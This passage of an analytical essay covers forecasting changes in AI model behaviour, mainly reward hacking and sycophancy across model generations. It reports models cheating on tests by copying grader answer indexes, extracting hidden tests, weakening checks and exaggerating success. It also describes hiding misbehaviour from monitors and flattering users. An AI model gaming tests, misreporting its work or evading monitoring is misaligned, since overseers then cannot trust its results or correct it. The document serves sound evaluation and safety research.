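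A general score may also be the wrong measure for the behaviour being forecast. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. For a forecast about altered tests, the gain in programming is probably more relevant than the overall gain.

METR's time horizon is easier to picture. METR times skilled people on each task, or estimates how long they would need, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The measure depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, 16 times the 8.5 minutes of a November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the revised suite, the same two models had horizons of 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59.

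When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. The same two models are 24 points apart on the index, so by that rule the newer model's horizon would be about 28 times as long, which falls between METR's two figures. The rule can distinguish a large jump from a small one, but I wouldn't use it for more precise comparisons.

### When cheating distorts the capability score

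The behaviour under study can also distort a measure of capability. This happened in June when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

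The size of the jump from GPT-5 then depends on what one does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 20 |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given | over 75 |

The multiples are approximate because they use METR's January figure for GPT-5, and in March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. METR doesn't regard any of the three horizons as a robust measurement, and it considers all values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

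METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

Other evidence narrows the range a little. The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is probably too low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that it would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but Sol scores higher than that model on Epoch AI's index (161.1 against 155.0). The highest estimate is hard to believe because METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

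This makes the analysis circular when the proxy is about reward hacking. Suppose a researcher plots how often models cheat against their time horizons. If she counts cheating as success, a model that cheats more will appear more capable, so she may find that cheating rises with capability even if honest ability hasn't changed. If she counts it as failure, the same model will appear less capable than it is. It would be better to measure capability on tasks that offer little opportunity to cheat. Where that isn't possible, she can repeat the analysis with each way of counting cheating and trust only the conclusions that hold every time.

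### What else changes in a transition

Even a perfect measurement of behaviour and capability leaves the cause open, because any of these may have changed:

- The pretraining data and the size of the network.
- The reinforcement learning environments, which are the practice tasks and the rules for rewarding success on them. A faulty rule can teach a habit, as it did with calculator hacking.
- The preference data, meaning records of which of two answers people or other models preferred. If flattering answers tend to win, the model learns to flatter.
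- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Changing it can alter behaviour overnight with no retraining.
- Deliberate mitigation, such as extra training against a fault that the developer already knows about.

An outsider with API access can often give both models the same system prompt, but can't undo the other changes. Three comparison designs deal with those changes differently.

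### The before-and-after comparison

The simplest method is to run the same tests on both models and subtract the old model's scores from the new model's. The difference is enough to score a forecast, but not to show that the mechanism the forecaster proposed caused the change.

Petrova and Burden's results show why it is difficult to credit an improvement to a particular change in one developer's training. The pass rate rose by 23 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, by 10 from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and by 8.5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro. Part of OpenAI's improvement may therefore come from something that all three developers were doing. How large a part is unclear, because the time between models differs from pair to pair.

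### The same-base pair

Comparing two models built on the same base model rules out pretraining as a cause of any difference between them. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are such a pair. They score 133.1 and 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, a gain about half the size of the one from GPT-4o to o1. If R1 alters tests more often than V3, the cause must be the later training or how the researcher ran the two models. Some of the evidence on reward hacking since reasoning models arrived comes from pairs like this.

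R1's gain depends on which version of V3 it is measured against. In March 2025, two months after R1, DeepSeek released an updated V3 that scored 137.1, which reduces the gain from 6.6 points to 2.6. The earlier V3 is the natural baseline for studying what reasoning training added, since the later one had further training of its own.

The design's weakness is the narrow-gain objection again, since it leaves out whatever new pretraining would have done in a real transition.

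### The difference between developers

When one developer makes a change and another doesn't, a researcher can compare how much each developer's models shifted. Economists call this difference-in-differences. In the following invented example, developer A adopts RL reasoning training between two generations and developer B does not. The figures are the share of tasks in which the model alters the tests.

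| Invented figures | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (adopts reasoning training) | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
| Developer B (does not) | 4% | 6% | +2 points |

estimated effect = (15 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 8 percentage points

In a before-and-after comparison at developer A alone, all 10 points would have looked like the effect of reasoning training. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that raised the rate at both companies, such as web text containing more examples of altered tests.

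The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without reasoning training A's rate would have risen by the same 2 points as B's. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether the two developers' rates moved together over earlier generations. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, though not proven. If A had also given its new model access to test files for the first time, the trends would not have been parallel, and the 8 points would include the effect of that access.

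The assumption also depends on the scale. B's rate rose by half. If A's would also have risen by half, it would have reached 7.5% instead of 7%, and the estimated effect would be 7.5 points. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the developers start from very different rates.

The hardest part in practice is finding a developer B. Frontier developers are few and quickly copy one another's successful methods, so a company that hasn't adopted one may differ from the rest in other ways. With only two companies, a single unrelated decision at either can produce the whole effect. I would treat an estimate from this design as a reason to look for a same-base pair, not as a substitute for one.

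### Small changes and ordinary variation

All three designs treat each model as having one rate, but that rate varies in real use. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT while the same model remained in service, and compared this variation with the change from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, however, the changes between deployments were larger.

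OpenAI sometimes updated the system prompt or made other adjustments during a deployment, so part of the weekly variation reflects changes to the product. Some of it is probably chance. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. At the observed rate of 5.6 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000, an average week of the sample would contain fewer than one such reply. The analysis leaves out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment.

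Small reported changes therefore deserve little confidence. The rate of unsafe replies about self-harm went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which is too small a change to show whether a forecast was right or wrong. The rate of hateful content went from 11.4 to 38.0, which is much harder to explain by ordinary variation. No method can reliably predict the direction of a difference that is mostly noise, which may partly explain why Williams and colleagues did so much worse on changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, where they got only 8 of 14 directions right.

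A forecaster can allow for this by measuring the old model over several weeks before the transition and setting a threshold in advance, such as counting any change smaller than a factor of 1.5 as no change. OpenAI also waited a week after GPT-5.4's release before collecting data for its test, which avoids the first days, when people may be trying the model out.

### Predictions that lead developers to fix the problem

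Suppose a proxy experiment suggests that the next model will flatter its users more. The developer reads the paper, changes its preference data, and releases a model that flatters less. The forecast was wrong about the released model but may have been right about the model the developer would have released without the warning. Counting every such case as a failure could give the most useful proxies the worst records.

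Developers can also hold back or retrain a model that fails their own tests, so the public never sees the version that would have confirmed the forecast.

The remedy is to state the prediction conditionally. Our forecaster, who expects a rise in altered tests, might write:

- If the developer reports no new training against altering tests, the rate on these programs will rise from 2% to about 6%.
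- If the developer reports such training, the rate will stay at 2% or fall.

Only the forecast for a model without the new training tests her proxy. If the developer reports a fix, the record should list her prediction of 6% as untested. Her other prediction can still be scored, but it is about how well the fix works.

Conditions like these are easy to abuse. Developers train against most of the faults they know about, so a forecaster who may cite any mitigation can excuse every miss. She should state what kind of mitigation would void the forecast and what will count as evidence of it, such as a statement in the system card. Someone who hasn't seen the new rate should decide whether the condition was met. She should also publish the number of void forecasts, because four correct predictions out of five look less impressive if another 15 were void.

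Developers can do better than this, because they can measure what the fix changed. They could test a saved version of the new model from before the extra training, or train two versions that differ only in the fix, much as Jagadeesh and colleagues did with beneficial behaviour. Outsiders can look at related behaviour that the fix didn't target. For example, if a developer trained its model not to alter tests, outsiders might check whether the model now invents results in spreadsheets.

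A lower rate after mitigation may also mean that the model has become better at hiding the behaviour or at recognizing tests. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misconduct was overt enough for OpenAI and METR to detect. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

Forecasts reconstructed from old papers rarely state any conditions, so the scorer has to find out afterwards whether a developer tried to fix the behaviour. Hindsight can also bias this step. It is safest to report two scores, one that counts every miss and one that leaves out cases where the developer had documented a fix.

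## Reward hacking after the arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, and within months testers reported that reasoning models cheated on tasks. Earlier experiments had given some reason to expect this. The researchers who ran them registered no forecasts about reasoning models, so anyone who scores the experiments has to work out what they implied.

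### Larger agents exploited flawed rewards more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to control simulated traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's insulin and a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they defined a true reward that captured what the designer wanted. They also defined nine flawed rewards across the simulations that captured it imperfectly. They trained agents on a flawed reward, then scored them on the true one. To imitate a gain in capability, they mostly enlarged the network, increasing its number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

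In one task, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The designer wanted short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and never let it merge. This raised the average speed because the cars on the main road went faster and far outnumbered the stopped car. But the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never arrived.

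Enlarging the network reduced the true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the reward dropped suddenly when agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating a trend would not catch every instance of reward hacking. They also expected hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures.

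In the other four cases, a larger network did not cause this harm. One proxy reward in Riverraid favoured surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and did well on both. The effect also depended on the kind of capability. With another Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward did not fall as the network grew, but it fell when the agent trained for longer.

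### A larger language model did no worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what happens when developers train a language model too hard against a reward model that predicts people's preferences imperfectly. The language model learns to write answers that score well but that people like less.

Asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and called its scores the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labelled pairs to train and check smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

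They measured the amount of optimization by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far a model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the small reward model rates highest. The gold score then follows

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

and with reinforcement learning it follows

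gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α reflects the early improvement and β the later damage. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-*n* sampling would reach its highest gold score of 1 at *d* = 2. At *d* = 4 the gold score would be zero, no better than before any optimization. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000. Such advance predictions are rare in this literature, but this one was about optimizing the same model further, not about moving to a more capable model.

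The researchers also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less because it started from better answers, but it didn't exploit the reward model more. The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both, and both gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail once models became able to actively manipulate the reward.

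Later work gave another reason to doubt that larger models must behave worse. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more than larger ones on simple features such as answer length. A more capable model might therefore avoid the crudest kinds of reward hacking.

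### The forecasts they imply

Pan and colleagues imply that more capable models will hack more, while Gao and colleagues imply that more training against an imperfect reward will produce more hacking, whatever the model's size. They may disagree about size because only the larger networks in the traffic task could learn to stop the car, whereas both of Gao's language models could already write the kinds of answer that the reward model scored too highly. The two groups also measured different things, since Gao and colleagues compared their two models after equal amounts of optimization.

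*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) suggests a further forecast, that a model rewarded for mild gaming will also game seriously, including on tasks it never trained on. Neither of the 2022 papers addressed this forecast, which matters most to users because they encounter a model only after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites Denison et al. among several studies in which rewarding certain hacks led to more harmful behaviour elsewhere.

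### From GPT-4o to o3

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closest to a fixed measurement across several transitions. Thaman gave 13 models the same tools, instructions and multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or searching server logs. The workspaces contained shortcuts of the kind found in ordinary test software. In one job, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it listed the files, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. Software recorded every command and used fixed rules to flag such exploits. A manual check of 50 flagged runs agreed with the rules in 47.

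Each model was tested on 40 six-step jobs, scored step by step, and 35 chains of linked steps. This gives about 275 scored items per model, which is consistent with the published confidence intervals. The last column shows how far off the persistence baseline would have been.

| Transition | Exploit rate before | Exploit rate after | Multiplicative error of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.9% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
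| o1 to o3 | 6.8% | 11.8% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.9% | 0.0% | about 22, after Jeffreys smoothing |

The last row skips Claude Sonnet 4, which Thaman didn't test. He warns against reading much into differences between models whose confidence intervals overlap, as those of o1 and o3 probably do. The other three changes are so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. Hacking became much more common when OpenAI and Anthropic introduced reasoning models, then almost disappeared from these tasks in a later Claude model.

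Other testers had already noticed the rise. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, implying a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, the tasks were harder, or the surrounding software was different.

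o3 cheated even when it could tell that the user did not want it to. In one case METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. On a task where o3 planned to hack in 80% of attempts, the figure stayed at 80% when it was asked not to cheat and rose to 95% when it was asked to use only the intended methods. With 20 attempts per wording, these differences could be chance, but no wording came close to stopping the behaviour.

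METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but it hadn't measured the earlier models in the same way, so these figures don't give the size of the change. They are probably also too low, because when METR tried two detection methods on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs, only two of the five hacks detected were found by both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, so these hacks also show that the behaviour existed before RL reasoning training.

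### Reports from 2026

Reward hacking continued in 2026. Rogero (2026) describes several of that year's cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often through elaborate efforts to steal the grading rubric. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

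METR ranked GPT-5.6 Sol as the public model that cheated most in its standard tests but published no rate, so the ranking shows that cheating increased but not by how much. R&D World reported that OpenAI's own system card acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In OpenAI's later simulation, GPT-6 Astra had roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, which suggests a decrease, although that count covers more than reward hacking.

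Most of this evidence comes from tests, but Rogero also describes an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce. Transluce looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged the behaviour severe in nearly 2% of the transcripts. No comparable figure exists for 2023 models, so it is unknown how much the rate in real use has changed.

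### What RL reasoning training adds

Comparing pairs of models built on the same base model rules out pretraining as a cause of the rise in reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs in eight settings. In one, the model acts as a sales agent who is short of a quarterly target and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model has to summarize several files, one of which is empty, and an automatic check covers only the format of the summaries. Inventing a summary of the empty file counts as a hack. In a third, the model gets a programming problem with one incorrect test, and any program that passes all the tests, including the incorrect one, counts as a hack.

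The model with more reinforcement learning hacked more often in every pair. The relative rise was 56% from DeepSeek V3 to R1 and 32% between two versions of OLMo 3, an open model. In the other two pairs, from Mistral and Qwen, hacking rose by between 56% and 170%. The small rise for OLMo is unsurprising because the earlier version had picked up some of R1's behavior before its own reinforcement learning began, by learning from reasoning written by R1 and another reasoning model.

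Averaged over the models, hacking rose by 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. The researchers suggest that coding made up much of the models' training. The models may have learned these particular tricks there, or a style of reasoning that leads to them.

Part of the 301% rise may also reflect greater ability. A program that fails the correct tests doesn't count as a hack, so a model that programs poorly can score zero without being honest. The researchers also note that the models without reasoning training often made too little progress on the file task for hacking to be possible, so their low rates are weak evidence of a low propensity to hack. The 43% rise is probably a better measure of the change in propensity. For coding, one could count hacks only among attempts that passed all the correct tests.

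The samples are moderate in size. The coding settings used 80 problems, and each model's sales result comes from 100 runs of the same prompt. Those runs give a fair estimate for that one situation, but a slightly different customer email might change the rate for every model.

The same study also tested the easiest proxy to run, which is giving the same model more time to reason. All six models hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking, and the two Claude models hacked at least as much with no reasoning at all. Extra thinking time therefore has a much weaker and less consistent effect than the training that taught models to reason.

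### A 56% rise and a 23-fold gap

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models and found a far larger difference. V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%), or 23 times as often. This seems to contradict the 56% rise that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured from V3 to R1.

DeepSeek made R1-Zero as an experiment, applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. To make R1, the company added supervised examples and further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. V3 had also been trained on supervised examples of good answers. R1-Zero therefore differs from V3 both in having had heavy reinforcement learning and in lacking supervised training that might have discouraged reward hacking. For this reason, Thaman treats the result as evidence about all the training after pretraining rather than reinforcement learning alone.

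The starting rates matter just as much. A model that already hacks in more than about 4.3% of cases can't become 23 times as likely to hack, because the new rate would exceed 100%. V3 had almost no hacks on Thaman's standard tasks, so any substantial rise produces a very large ratio. On harder versions of the same tasks, V3 hacked in 3.9% of cases and R1-Zero in 22.3%. The ratio falls to 5.7, although the gap widens from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points.

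The two studies also used different tasks. Thaman's agents had tools, files and long sequences of steps. Five of the eight settings in the other study involved no coding, and reasoning training mattered least in those five, so an average over all eight will be lower than a result from tool-using work alone.

Thaman's ratio is fragile because V3 produced so few exploits. With 275 scored items, his percentages correspond to roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. One fewer exploit by V3 would have made the ratio 38, and one more would have made it 13. He also reports that V3's rate was between 0.4% and 0.8% in each of four task families. With about 69 items per family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.5%, so those rates can't come from simple counts. The agreement between the families therefore adds little support for the ratio.

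The gap between two exploits and 38 is still very unlikely to be chance, but for these reasons a forecaster could not take 23 as the factor by which reasoning training raises hacking. Both studies support a rise, and its size depends on the models and the tasks.

### Do more capable models hack more?

RL reasoning training also makes models more capable, so the same-base pairs can't fully separate the two explanations. If capability were the cause, more capable models should hack more, even across developers with different training.

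The published evidence is divided on whether more capable models hack more. According to Rogero, an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, also found that hacking rises with capability, but its exception was Claude. SpecBench, another benchmark, found that more capable models hack less.

In a rough check using Thaman's results, the rank correlation between task success and exploit rate across his 13 models is 0.06, or practically zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no exploits. R1-Zero had the most exploits and a success rate of 81.2%, only 3.4 points above V3's. Without the two Claude 4.5 models, however, the correlation rises to 0.59. Such a large effect from two models by one developer may explain why other studies have found exceptions for particular developers.

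Greater capability may also either increase or reduce reward hacking. A stronger model is better at finding and carrying out exploits, but it needs them less often because it can do more of the work honestly. ImpossibleBench gives models tests that no honest solution can pass, so extra skill can help a model pass only by cheating. On tasks a strong model can complete, the reduced need for exploits may outweigh the greater ability to use them.

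Thaman's results on harder tasks fit this account. He gave models larger files and less time without changing the available exploits, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. The Claude 4.5 models, which had not hacked on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% (Sonnet) and 1.2% (Opus). Neither increase is significant on its own, but a rise in all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance. A better model might therefore hack less on older tasks but just as much on the harder ones people start giving it.

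The low Claude rates need the same caution. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found the least hacking in Claude models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4). Yet Opus 4.6 tried to hack in most of its attempts at the early MirrorCode tasks. In Cursor's audit, a model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark and judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. These results show that a low rate on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another, but the tests differ too much to show that newer Claude models hack more than older ones.

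The opportunity to cheat can affect exploit rates more than a model's capability or training does. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the grading software, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while models succeeded at the tasks about as often as before. If a forecast doesn't describe the test environment, it is therefore almost impossible to judge whether it got the size of a change right.

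### Capability or training on checkable rewards?

The early experiments could not distinguish these causes well. Pan and colleagues trained every agent directly on a flawed reward and varied the agents' size. They showed only that larger networks exploit a flawed reward more when trained on it. Language models were mostly not trained this way until developers began applying reinforcement learning heavily to tasks with automatic checks, such as programs with tests. A reader in 2022 who took the paper to be about capability alone would have expected hacking to grow steadily with each generation of larger models.

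Several observations favour training as the main cause of the rise:

- R1-Zero succeeded at only slightly more of Thaman's tasks than V3 but hacked far more often.
- Claude Opus 4.5 was more successful than any reasoning model from OpenAI in the same study and did not hack on the standard tasks.
- Anthropic says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes code to fit particular tests at least partly because its training rewarded this, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report.
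- OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research gave o3 further training in situations where the user and the grader wanted different things. Rogero reports that o3 increasingly sided with the grader as the training went on.

Calculator hacking fits too, since it came from a faulty reward and appeared in a model that was no more capable than its predecessor.

Capability may still matter, because a model has to be able to find a loophole before training can reward it for doing so. The models of 2022 could not have found many of the exploits METR describes. To settle the matter, a study would need to compare models before and after a large gain from pretraining alone, with the reinforcement learning held fixed, on tasks that leave room to hack. None of these studies makes that comparison.

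Gao and colleagues were therefore closer to right about the mechanism, because in their experiments exploitation grew with the amount of optimization and not with model size. This was partly luck, since they studied learned reward models, whereas the recent cases mostly involve programs that check answers, and they measured behaviour in training and not on new tasks. Their finding about model size also remains untested, because no transition between model generations has changed only model size.

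Pan and colleagues' warning about sudden changes is harder to judge. Exploit rates of 0.9%, 6.8% and 11.8% for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 could lie on a steep curve or on either side of a jump, and we can't tell which from three points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether hacking appears gradually or abruptly during reasoning training. Developers could find out by testing versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

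### Did hacking spread to wider misconduct?

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) tested whether learning to hack rewards in training leads to worse misbehaviour. As Rogero summarizes their work, a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though nobody fully understands why. These results support Denison and colleagues' forecast under laboratory conditions.

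For released models, the evidence is only suggestive. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol both cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. This doesn't show that learning to hack caused the concealment. METR took Sol's open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking, but METR's own tests focused on capability, not alignment. To check for a causal link, OpenAI could train two versions of a model from the same starting point, one with loopholes in its tasks and one without, and test both for deception.

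### Scoring the three forecasts

Pan and colleagues are scored on Thaman's four transitions, all of which exceed the 1.5-fold threshold. Three were rises, so their directional accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The miss may be due to a deliberate fix, since Anthropic had publicly traced the fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its training. If Anthropic documented such a fix, the second score, which excludes those cases, would be 3 out of 3. Always predicting a rise would have produced the same two scores.

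| Entry | Pan and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Denison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | More capable models will exploit flawed rewards more | More optimization against an imperfect reward will eventually make true performance worse | Models rewarded for mild gaming will go on to serious gaming |
| Date | January 2022 | October 2022 | June 2024 |
| Registered or reconstructed | Reconstructed | Reconstructed for reasoning models | Reconstructed |
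| Direction | Right in 3 of 4 transitions | Right in all five same-base comparisons, if more hacking on new tasks counts as worse performance | Right in later training experiments, untested across a transition |
| Size | None predicted | None predicted for later models | None scored |
| Mechanism | Partly supported: hacking followed training more closely than capability | Largely supported, though the later rewards were mostly automatic checks | Supported in the laboratory, unproven in released models |

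## Sycophancy: a predicted rise that did not hold steadily

In 2022 Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, one of the best-known warnings about larger language models. They found that larger models repeated their users' opinions more often. They made no forecast about future products, but others could easily extend the trend.

### Larger models agreed more

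Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic's internal models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The questions came from surveys on politics, philosophy and language-processing research, and had no agreed answers. In each prompt, an invented user introduced himself in a way that revealed his views, then asked the model to pick an option. The prompt ended just before the choice, so the researchers could measure the probability the model assigned to each option. They counted how often the option that matched the user's views received the higher probability. With two options, a model unaffected by the introduction would match the user about half the time.

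In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. The researchers saw no obvious reason for the increase, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. If so, agreement should keep rising with capability unless developers counteract it.

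OpenAI's base models didn't show the trend. *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a forum post, put the language-processing questions to models that had only been pretrained. The older davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, both close to chance. Perez suggested that the two studies might have calculated agreement differently, and another reader noticed a difference in the prompts. The post's author tried both changes, but neither affected the results much. Two of OpenAI's further-trained models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did side with the user, so later training seems to have mattered more than size for OpenAI's models.

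Even in 2023, a forecaster who had seen all three results should have expected the size effect to depend on the developer.

### Do people reward agreement?

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model used in this training, called a preference model, learns from people's choices between answers, so if people prefer flattering answers, the chatbot can learn to flatter. Perez and colleagues compared models after different amounts of this training and found similar levels of sycophancy in all of them, including models with no such training. Their experiment therefore gave little reason to think that human feedback caused the sycophancy.

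Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in the preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

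The preference model behind Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model. A persuasive answer endorsing the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

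Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, such as praising an argument because the user liked it. But best-of-*n* sampling with up to 32 answers reduced two kinds. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback can't have been the only cause. The results suggest that a developer that gives users' approval more weight in training will probably get a more agreeable model, but they don't show how much more agreeable it will be.

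Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked the explanation on three datasets and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, however, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Preference data can therefore teach a model to flatter, but how strongly depends on whose preferences the developer collects and what they are asked to judge.

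People don't seem to want unlimited flattery either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. Those who got a version instructed to be more sycophantic found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

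OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the update, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

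This fits the mechanism that Sharma and colleagues proposed. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI describes these updates as new training applied after pretraining. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The case is also well known because it went wrong. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and if another one gave more weight to user feedback without any ill effect, nobody would have written a public explanation of it.

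OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add one.

### What later releases showed

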